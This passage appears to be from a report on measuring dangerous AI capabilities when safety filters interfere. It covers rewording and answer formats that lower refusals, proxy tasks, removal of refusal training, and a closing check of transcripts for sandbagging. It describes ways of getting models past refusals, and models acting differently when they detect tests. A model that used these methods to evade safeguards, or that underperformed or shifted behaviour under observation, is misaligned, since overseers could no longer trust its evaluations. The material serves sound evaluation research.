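Outside the biosecurity tests, most of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case it had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens, and in 40% of cases it had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. An evaluator could not have predicted from the questions alone which of these tasks the filters would stop. LatchBio advises users to turn on a fallback model so that they don't lose their work. This is sensible for a laboratory, but an evaluator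 who does the same gets a score that mixes the results of two models.

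## What rewording and answer format change

When an evaluator rewords a blocked task until it gets through, the score may change because the model and its filters are less likely to block the new wording, or because the new wording changes the task. To measure how well the model does the original task, the evaluator needs wording that gets through without changing what the task requires.

Changing a single word can change whether a model refuses a prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that open-weight models (models anyone can download) had refused, and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Across eight models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. The synonyms kept the meaning, so the models were refusing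 the same tasks less often. In other prompts, a phrase such as "without getting caught" triggered the refusal. Deleting the phrase lowered the refusal rate by 4 to 50 points, but it also changed what the prompt asked for.

### How a new wording can change the task

An evaluator may get a hacking task past a filter by asking the model to explain a flaw instead of exploiting it, but the new score can hide large differences in skill. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were almost equally good at gaining control of the processor's registers, but Mythos 5 was much better at writing full exploits. A reworded test that measured only register control would have missed that difference.

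New wording can also make a task easier. If the original task was to find a flaw somewhere in a large program, and the evaluator instead asks about one function so that the request looks like routine debugging, the model no longer has to work out where to look. Splitting a long task into short questions also makes it easier, because the model no longer has to plan the steps. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents only to judge whether to accept a task, the agents didn't have to do any of the biology work.

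Some rewordings tell the model that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias a measurement in either direction, because a model that detects a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, with and without a statement that a grader would assess the response. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those with the statement. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance slightly more than the statement about a grader did, so the effect isn't specific to tests.

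A model's refusal rate may also depend on what it thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts and classified its written reasoning. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of ability, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of safety. These are only correlations, and some prompts probably both look like safety tests and provoke refusals. To test for causation, they also inserted remarks about being tested into the model's reasoning, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect.

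Rewording a request can reduce refusals without producing more usable answers, so counting only refusals can mislead evaluators. Nayan and colleagues gave one small model 2,587 requests twice, once as real and once as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical version, but compliance stayed at about 11%, and ambiguous responses rose by about as much as refusals fell.

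### Removing statements of authorization

Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, found that models helped less readily when users said that the work was authorized, though evaluators and security professionals may expect the opposite. Its paper, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, and the three models in the study, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them.

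The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending "blue team", and 11.6% of the rest. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive. Refusal rates also varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about securing system configurations and none about analyzing logs.

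The researchers therefore told a language model to rewrite the prompts, removing signs of authorization or affiliation but keeping the technical intent and security terms. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may treat a claim of authorization as a sign that the request is risky, or may have learned that attackers often make such claims.

The published percentages imply that only a hundred or so prompts mentioned authorization, so the drop reflects a changed outcome for only about ten of them. The paper also doesn't mention rerunning the original prompts. It says that the researchers rephrased "refused prompts", and if they rephrased only those, some would probably have been answered on a second attempt without any change.

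The rewriting model may also have changed more than the authorization. In the paper's one example, a student wants a tool that tries default passwords on web applications, for a "competition try-out" and to train a team. In the rewritten request, the English is tidier, and the tool is for a "challenge" and to improve the user's skills. Llama 3.3 refused the first version and answered the second, but the example doesn't show which edits changed its response.

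The refusal counts are rough. The researchers identified refusals by searching the responses for standard phrases, and on a sample of 200 this method agreed with human reviewers 80% of the time. It labeled 50% of the sample as refusals, while the reviewers labeled 35%. The paper's 12.2% figure combines flat refusals, deflections and vague answers, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as outright refusals. Nobody graded the answers, which is the most important limit for a capability evaluator. The study is evidence that removing a statement can make a model respond more often, but it doesn't show whether the responses were good.

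Changing a few words may not be enough to get models to answer hacking prompts. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Classifiers that used a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those that used only attack-related words and authorization terms scored 0.57. If models respond to the overall meaning, an evaluator may have to change the substance of a task. Concealing a task's purpose may not help either, as Liu and colleagues found with their DNA-screening task.

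### Multiple choice and open questions

Changing the answer format can remove a model's refusals almost completely. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the 3,668 four-option questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. They then asked each question without the options, ten times with Llama and eight times with Qwen. They also had to reword 830 of the questions (23%), for example those that began "Which of the following".

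Llama refused 10.1% of open-ended attempts (3,713 of 36,680), and Qwen refused 1.3% (375 of 29,344). In the multiple-choice version, both models almost always picked a letter, even on questions they usually refused when no options were given. They got those questions right about as often as other questions. The analysis includes 154 questions that Llama answered correctly as multiple choice but refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts.

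Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and they used a technique called the tuned lens to estimate, at each layer, which word the model would produce next. In Llama, with multiple-choice questions, the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal (as in "I can't"), stayed close to zero. With open questions, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11. Qwen showed the same pattern, but it appeared in later layers than in Llama.

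The researchers also measured how closely Llama's internal activity matched a pattern associated with refusal. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and clearly harmful ones 0.34. Questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in their open form and just under 0.04 as multiple choice, which is close to the harmless level. The difference in Qwen was too weak to confirm the finding.

To test whether choosing a letter actively suppresses refusal, they disabled the ten attention heads (small components within the layers) that contributed most to the choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports the explanation for Llama, but most of the suppression remained, and refusals did not return in Qwen.

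The most useful result for test design is that showing Llama the answer options wasn't enough to remove its refusals. On the questions it usually refused, the probability that it would begin a refusal was still about 0.5 when it saw the options without being told to reply with only a letter. Adding that instruction cut the probability to about 0.05. *My Answer is C* (2024) and *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which tested mostly older models, similarly found that models generally refused less when the prompt restricted how they could answer. *My Answer is C* also found that a model's most likely first word can differ from the answer it goes on to write. Epifantsev and colleagues looked only at the first word of the multiple-choice responses, so they may have missed some refusals.

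A high score on multiple-choice WMDP is good evidence that a model can recognize hazardous facts. Because the format suppresses refusals, it may measure that knowledge better than open questions do. A high score doesn't show whether the model would give the same facts to a user who asked openly, so it isn't evidence that refusal training failed. A separate safety classifier can still block questions in this format, as Fable 5's did with many multiple-choice exam questions.

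A correct letter also doesn't show that the model could have produced the answer without the options, since it may have guessed or ruled out implausible ones. Epifantsev and colleagues didn't grade the open-ended answers, so their study can't show how much the options helped.

Multiple-choice options can raise scores a lot on harmless questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same news questions with and without five answer options. They scored 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which AI model did the grading. Guessing at random on the questions they couldn't otherwise answer would have added only about 6 points, so the options must have helped in other ways too.

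*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found a smaller gap of 9.2 points on the MMLU exam. On two safety benchmarks, multiple-choice scores were lower than open-ended ones, by 5 points for social bias and 20 points for flattering the user. Software extracted the multiple-choice letters while an AI judge graded the open-ended answers, so part of each gap may come from the grading. Some questions also make no sense without their answer options. Human annotators checked for such questions in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). An evaluator who converts a hazardous-knowledge test should do the same, or unanswerable questions will count as gaps in the model's knowledge.

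### How far scores move when the meaning stays the same

Even a careful paraphrase can change a score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on original and paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning, and human reviewers agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning as the originals. The researchers also turned off the random sampling that normally makes a model's answers vary.

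Average accuracy mostly changed by 5 percentage points or less, usually downward. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on a set of school mathematics problems. Results on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the original answer was right and the most common answer across the paraphrases was wrong, or the reverse.

An evaluator can therefore trust an average over many reworded tasks more than any single result. A model that solves one reworded exploit task may still have failed the original. Trying several wordings and keeping the best result would bias the score upward, because each new wording gives the model another chance.

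*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests that models may have memorized published questions and that paraphrasing disrupts this. A lower score on the new wording could then be closer to the model's real ability than the original score. Prompts designed to get around safeguards can further reduce answer quality. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this loss is smaller in stronger models but persists on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

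### Running both wordings without the filters

An evaluator can measure the effect of a rewording by giving the original and reworded tasks to an unfiltered model. Since no filter affects the scores, any difference between them beyond chance must come from the wording.

| Model | Original wording | New wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 15% | 66% | +51 points |
| Unfiltered | 60% | 72% | +12 points |

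The reworded tasks are easier, since even the unfiltered model gains 12 points on them. The filtered model's 51-point gain therefore overstates how much ability the filter was hiding. Its reworded score of 66% is 6 points above the true ability on the original tasks, 60%, because the easier wording adds 12 points and the remaining blocks take away 6. If the remaining blocks had taken away 12 points, the reworded score would have matched the true one by coincidence.

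Here "unfiltered" has to mean that the classifiers are off and the model no longer refuses. If the evaluator turns off only the classifiers, the new wording can still raise the score by making the model refuse less often. Counting refusals under each wording would show whether this happened.

The check also needs enough tasks. If a model solved 20 of 100 tasks only in the new wording and 8 only in the old one, the gain would be 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 22 points. Comparing results task by task is safer than comparing totals, because a model can get the same score under two wordings while solving different tasks.

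Someone with full access to an unfiltered model could report its score on the original tasks without rewording them. The check is more useful when a developer or a government institute runs it once and publishes the result, so that outside evaluators know how far the new wording shifts the score. Outside evaluators could run the check on an unfiltered open-weight model, but they would have to assume that the wording affects that model and the filtered one equally. In Faghih and colleagues' results, paraphrasing the same factual benchmark raised one Qwen model's accuracy by 2.9 points and lowered another's by 3.9.

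*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared two open-weight models with versions that third parties had modified to refuse less, using 78 tasks that involve attacking known flaws in web applications. Some runs added a statement that the work was authorized and that the evaluator owned all the targets. The original and modified versions of GLM-5.3-Flash each solved 23 tasks without the statement and 21 with it. This gives no sign that the statement worked by reducing refusals, but the comparison is uncertain by about 9 points in either direction.

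The original DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 17 tasks without the statement and 24 with it, a gain that could be due to chance. If the gain is real, the statement may have made the model more willing, or it may have helped by identifying the kind of target. Zabihi and Pelaseyed didn't run the modified DeepSeek with the statement. Doing so could have helped separate the two explanations, but only if the modified version refuses less, which they did not establish.

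## What harmless substitute tasks can show

When filters keep blocking a task, an evaluator can replace it with a less harmful proxy that filters are less likely to block. Outsiders can then test the model that the public uses. Researchers can also publish a proxy for others to check and reuse, whereas publishing a set of real weapons questions would help attackers.

The evaluator then has to argue from the proxy to the dangerous task. A high proxy score is good evidence of a dangerous capability only if three things are true:

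1. The proxy requires the same skills as the dangerous task.
2. The model would apply those skills as well to the dangerous task as it does to the proxy.
3. Nothing else about the dangerous task is hard enough to stop the model or the person using it.

A model that plans a good experiment with a harmless virus may still lack facts about a dangerous one, or withhold them. Even if it supplied a good plan for the dangerous virus, its user might be unable to get the materials or do the laboratory work.

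Skill at a harmless substitute task may not carry over to the hazardous one if a developer has removed hazardous knowledge and left the rest. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, to forget hazardous material. Its accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give, while its score on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its introductory virology. An evaluator would therefore have detected the change using virology as the proxy, but not using college biology.

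A proxy should therefore closely resemble the dangerous task. But filters are more likely to block a close proxy, as Fable 5's filters did with virology questions, and avoiding such blocks is part of the reason for using a proxy.

### Questions that border on hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice benchmark that Li and colleagues built to measure hazardous knowledge in language models and to test methods for removing it. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a language model in biology, chemistry or hacking. They then wrote questions on knowledge that leads to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, so a question might cover only one of these.

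At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The project cost more than $200,000.

The team had removed 122 biology questions from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. To check the benchmark, it tested Zephyr on them before and after the forgetting procedure. Both times, the model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions are a fair guide to the withheld ones. But the test used only one small model, and the procedure had damaged even its knowledge of introductory virology, so scores on almost any questions about viruses would probably have fallen together. The withheld questions also test only knowledge, so the check can't show that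 WMDP scores predict the ability to make anything.

Later work found that models can answer many of the questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Three models that were given the answer options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, whereas three models guessing at random would all be right on only about 20. A biology score of 50% may therefore show very little knowledge.

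However, a model that picks the right option without seeing the question may still be using real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model can sometimes infer the question from the options and then answer it from what it knows. One of the 405 questions asks what a certain influenza enzyme does. A model that knows virology could pick the right option because it accurately describes how the virus copies itself, but a model could also pick it because it is the longest of the four. Dropping all 405 questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did for one version of the test, probably removes some valid ones.

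Ho and Berg (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than practical work, possibly because the benchmark was mainly used for research on making models forget information. The best models had also come close to the maximum score by mid-2025. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a benchmark would be reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, and Li and colleagues had made a similar point about WMDP. A model may know every fact and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. The multiple-choice format nearly eliminates refusals but doesn't solve this problem.

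Even a low score is less reassuring if the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology from a dataset and trained models on it from scratch. These models knew much less about the subject than one trained on the full data, but they did well on a separate test when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with web search might therefore be more useful to an attacker than its WMDP score implies. O'Brien and colleagues add that the attacker could probably have found the passage without the model.

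### Rice, RNA and viral shells

In June 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5 could replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a novel biological weapon. Part of its evidence came from harmless tasks, which it ran on the final model because they rarely provoked refusals. (The system card is inconsistent about the rice exercise. Another passage has participants in the human-run tests "generally" using an earlier helpful-only version.)

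In the rice exercise, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical fungus engineered to resist RNA-based treatments. Three teams included plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading experts on the fungus or the disease it causes. The other three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had canceled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest evidence from any single test that the model might be near the threshold for novel weapons.

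Six teams are too few to rule out a modest specialist advantage. The table shows how often generalists would take the top two places, depending on how often a specialist team would beat a generalist team head to head. It assumes that each place goes to one of the remaining teams with a probability proportional to its strength.

| Specialist beats generalist | Generalists take the top two places |
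|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 20% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.7% |

The exercise is therefore fair evidence that specialists did not have a large advantage over generalists when both used Mythos 5. It doesn't show that the model removed such an advantage, because no team worked without the model. The generalists may instead have been unusually good or had better partners. The exercise also required novel approaches, which may have made the specialists' experience less useful. Expert graders estimated that producing the plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days, but nobody tried it.

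Protecting rice is also a very different task from making a weapon. Anthropic ran a more direct trial in which five teams of three planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help. The non-experts reported moderate to high benefit at most stages, but the least in acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps. A plan to protect a crop doesn't have to overcome those obstacles. The two exercises used different people and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the direct trial's results were less alarming.

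Anthropic's two automated proxies came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5's average over eight attempts was above the 75th percentile of these people for design and above the 90th for prediction. One attempt produced a better design than the best human's.

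The other task concerns the protein shell, or capsid, of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model sees 1,000 unpublished variants of the shell and estimates the chance that each one will assemble correctly. Anthropic counted performance as notable if a model beat ESM-2, a specialist protein model, by reasoning alone. Every model it tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward did so, so passing does little to distinguish Mythos 5 from the others. In a more informative variation, Anthropic supplied public data on a different type of the virus. Most of the other Claude models did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 did about equally well. Anthropic sees this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

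These two tasks test skill better than the rice exercise does. The models can't have memorized unpublished sequences, and Dyno could grade the answers against known values instead of expert opinion. But each task measures only one property, which is a small part of what a weapon would require. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that a highly dangerous agent would probably need several traits at once, such as the ability to spread and to cause severe disease.

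Anthropic calls both tasks "necessary but insufficient" indicators. "Necessary" may be too strong, because a well-equipped team could use specialist design software and wouldn't need the language model to have this skill. Anthropic also couldn't test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch.

### Checks against laboratory work

The most direct way to check a proxy is to give the same model both the proxy and the dangerous task. For hacking, evaluators can do this fairly safely by having the model attack an isolated copy of the software, as in Anthropic's Firefox test. In biology, this check would require making a dangerous pathogen, so researchers compare proxies with more realistic or physical tasks that are still harmless.

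Scores usually fall when a test becomes more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced an earlier biology benchmark with open questions, many of which require the model to find information or work with files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, the largest comparison with physical work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. One group could use leading language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The researchers chose models with strong results on biology benchmarks and had the safety classifiers switched off. Even so, only 4 of the 77 people with language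 models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

The trial couldn't rule out a real benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19% in the two groups. People with language models got further through the steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated their success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also well over a year old now. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, but they had only eight and ten participants, so they add little evidence.

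Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate what novices gain from models, because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded an image for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

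On computer-based tasks, models of about the same generation helped novices much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology task for which both groups received the key research paper, and the group without language models scored slightly higher, 58% against 53%. A proxy can therefore show a large benefit or none depending on what the evaluator gives the comparison group.

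Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones, though they warn against directly comparing such different studies. They also cite an analysis arguing that the need for hands-on skill is overstated, because current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But accurate guidance does not show that a user can do the lab work, and the novices in the trial often struggled to get useful guidance or act on it.

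Proxies can also understate ability. In one part of ABC-Bench, a model writes code that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, and a simulator checks the result. Liu and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real robot. All three attempts produced the correct DNA, a higher success rate than in simulation. The researchers think the model did better because a person passed each error message back to it until the code ran, while in simulation it didn't always check its work. But three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The test also used a commercial kit with the supplier's sample DNA.

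The same benchmark shows why beating human experts on a proxy can mean less than it seems. Experienced biologists averaged only 20% on the robot task, partly because of programming mistakes, though many of them could presumably have joined the DNA by hand.

Physical trials are proxies too. Ho and Berg point out that a trial can overstate the danger if the task is too simple or the organizers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to build. It can understate the danger if it is too short or the participants are less determined than a real attacker. Hong and colleagues' trial could have erred in either direction, because it provided a full laboratory but lasted only eight weeks.

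Some developers test the dangerous task itself, but only on paper. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much its Beam model and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Because the plans were for the dangerous virus itself, the company didn't have to assume that skills carry over from a harmless one. But the result wasn't statistically significant. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory either, so the trial couldn't show whether a novice could carry them out.

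## What happens when refusal training is removed

A developer can give the dangerous task itself, rather than a proxy, to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. That version's score is a good estimate of full capability only if removing the refusals leaves the model's skills intact and the new version performs as well as it can. Most of the public evidence on this comes from open-weight models, which outsiders can modify. Nearly all of these models are smaller and older than today's leading models.

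### Willingness multiplied by accuracy

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared models from Meta's Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family before and after removing their safeguards. The ideal test would pair realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but publishing such a set would be a hazard in itself. The toolkit therefore measures two things separately and multiplies them:

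effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model helps with. For biology, the toolkit uses 283 AI-written questions about biological weapons. Accuracy is measured on WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy benchmark, whose questions models rarely refuse. A model that helps with 80% of the dangerous questions and gets 85% of the WMDP questions right scores 0.68 (0.80 × 0.85).

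| Model (billions of parameters) | Original | Safeguards removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 (405) | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
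| Qwen2.5 (32) | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

*Biology scores, calculated from the rates that Dombrowski and colleagues published for versions retrained to comply. Gaps may differ from the rounded scores by 0.01.*

Except in the smallest Qwen model, this retraining changed biology accuracy by at most one percentage point, while compliance rose from 3% to 80% in the largest Llama model. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the original safeguards made the models less willing to help but left their knowledge in place. That is probably right for knowledge, but the toolkit records the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to answer. Choosing a letter also takes much less skill than planning an experiment, so the result doesn't show that the retraining would preserve performance on longer tasks equally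 well.

They also conclude that the gap widens with model size. In each family, the largest model has a wider gap than the smallest, but the gap doesn't widen at every step between them. In the Llama family, it shrinks between 8 and 70 billion parameters because the original Llama 3.3 already helped with 18% of the dangerous questions. The older Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which the researchers tested but left out of their charts, helped with 39%, and its gap is only 0.34.

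The gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards can widen because the model refuses more often, not just because it is more capable. The gap was 0.57 larger for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 0.24 higher without safeguards. With safeguards, it scored 0.33 lower because it refused more often.

The smallest Qwen model has a negative gap because the retraining damaged it. It became less accurate and, unexpectedly, less compliant, helping with 51% of the dangerous questions, down from 74%. An evaluator who took the retrained version's score as the upper limit of the model's capability would have underestimated what the original could do.

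The score is also hard to interpret as an absolute level of danger. A model that never refused and guessed at random would score about 0.25. If it always picked the longest option instead, it would score 0.46, based on the accuracy O'Brien and colleagues found for that strategy. The smallest Llama model scored lower than that without its safeguards.

Dombrowski and colleagues note that they studied only two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards. They add that multiplying the two rates overstates the danger if a model is less accurate on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for the toolkit to modify, so they used a separate setup, which makes that model's place in the trend a little less certain.

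### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a version that no longer refused and for versions with further training in biology or hacking. The version that no longer refused turned down close to 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam.

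In biology, the modifications had their clearest effect on a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model refused to answer them and scored about zero. After further training, the biology version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. The other main biology tests used mostly harmless questions that the released model seldom refused. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing questions.

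The hacking results were very different because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. Further training raised its score on professional-level contest problems slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Several other attempts to improve its performance each added at most four percentage points. In simulated networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every version failed every task unless it got hints.

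Removing refusals can reveal hidden ability only where the model was refusing. Zabihi and Pelaseyed's hacking test fits this pattern, since the original and modified versions of GLM-5.3-Flash solved the same number of tasks. When the two versions of a model score about the same, an evaluator needs the refusal rate to tell whether the safeguards had little effect on skill or were never triggered.

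A model that complies may still perform below its best, so OpenAI added training, tools and repeated attempts to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The biology version still remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

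The biology version scored below a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on most of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that the modified model did not reach the "High" threshold in biology or hacking. But the study may have missed some of the model's ability. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small, their tools simple, and most of their tests harmless proxies.

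### Damage to other skills

Removing refusals can make a model worse at harmless tasks. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning problems. Versions with refusals removed generally scored lower than the originals. The paper suggests that refusal and general ability partly overlap inside the model, so changing one disrupts the other.

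The amount of damage seems to depend on the method. Dombrowski and colleagues had an AI judge rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Retraining lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rating from 93% to 70% and the largest Llama model's from 97% to 92%. A second method, without retraining, changed no model's rating by more than five points. Trivia questions need little reasoning, though, so they might miss the kind of damage that appeared on the harder tests. OpenAI's refusal-free version of gpt-oss kept its GPQA score, so a developer with enough resources can apparently avoid at least some of the loss.

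Before trusting an unfiltered model's score on a dangerous task, an evaluator can give the original and modified versions harmless tasks that need similar skills. If the modified version does worse, its score on the dangerous task is probably too low. One such check isn't enough, because it can miss the damage. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 23 points in answer quality but no biology accuracy, so a multiple-choice biology test would have shown no damage.

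Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, show how much the answer format can matter after refusals are removed. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about film directors and added a defense meant to mislead anyone who tried to remove the refusals. When they removed the refusals from five defended versions, the refusal rate fell from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%.

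| Test after removing refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Writing the answer, with the defense | 0–46% |
| Writing the answer, without the defense | 57–61% |
| Choosing among four directors, with the defense | 94–99% |

*Ranges across versions of the model, from Proud and Fram.*

The multiple-choice results show that some of these models could still recognize most of the facts, although an evaluator who saw only their written answers might conclude that they had lost the facts entirely. The comparison is imperfect because the two formats used different questions, and the researchers kept only modified versions that still scored at least 90% on recognition. The experiment also can't show whether the defense hid the facts or removing the refusals damaged the model's ability to recall them.

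A refusing model's ability to recognize the right answer may be of little practical use. In a second experiment, Proud and Fram trained models to refuse geography questions and had a weaker model suggest possible answers. When the suggestions included the right answer, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, close to an unmodified model's 96.2%. But over all 159 questions, the refusing models were right 83.7% of the time, so a user would have done just as well by taking the weaker model's most common suggestion, which was right 85.2% of the time.

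Saving a modified model can also change it. Developers often train models at high numerical precision and release them at a lower one, and rounding can erase small changes to the weights. On a test of programming skill, Proud and Fram estimate that the lower precision erased 82% of what their gentlest retraining had restored (95% interval: 51% to 107%). Stronger retraining kept almost all of its effect. An evaluator should therefore test the saved copy, which may perform differently from the model during training.

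### Anthropic's review of its helpful-only model

Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Mythos 5 are the main public evidence on whether a leading helpful-only model still refuses tasks or sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic checked 2,440 evaluation transcripts for signs of both.

| Type of evaluation | Version tested | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Helpful-only | 1,700 |
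| Hacking | Mythos 5 | 500 |
| AI research and development | Mythos 5 | 240 |

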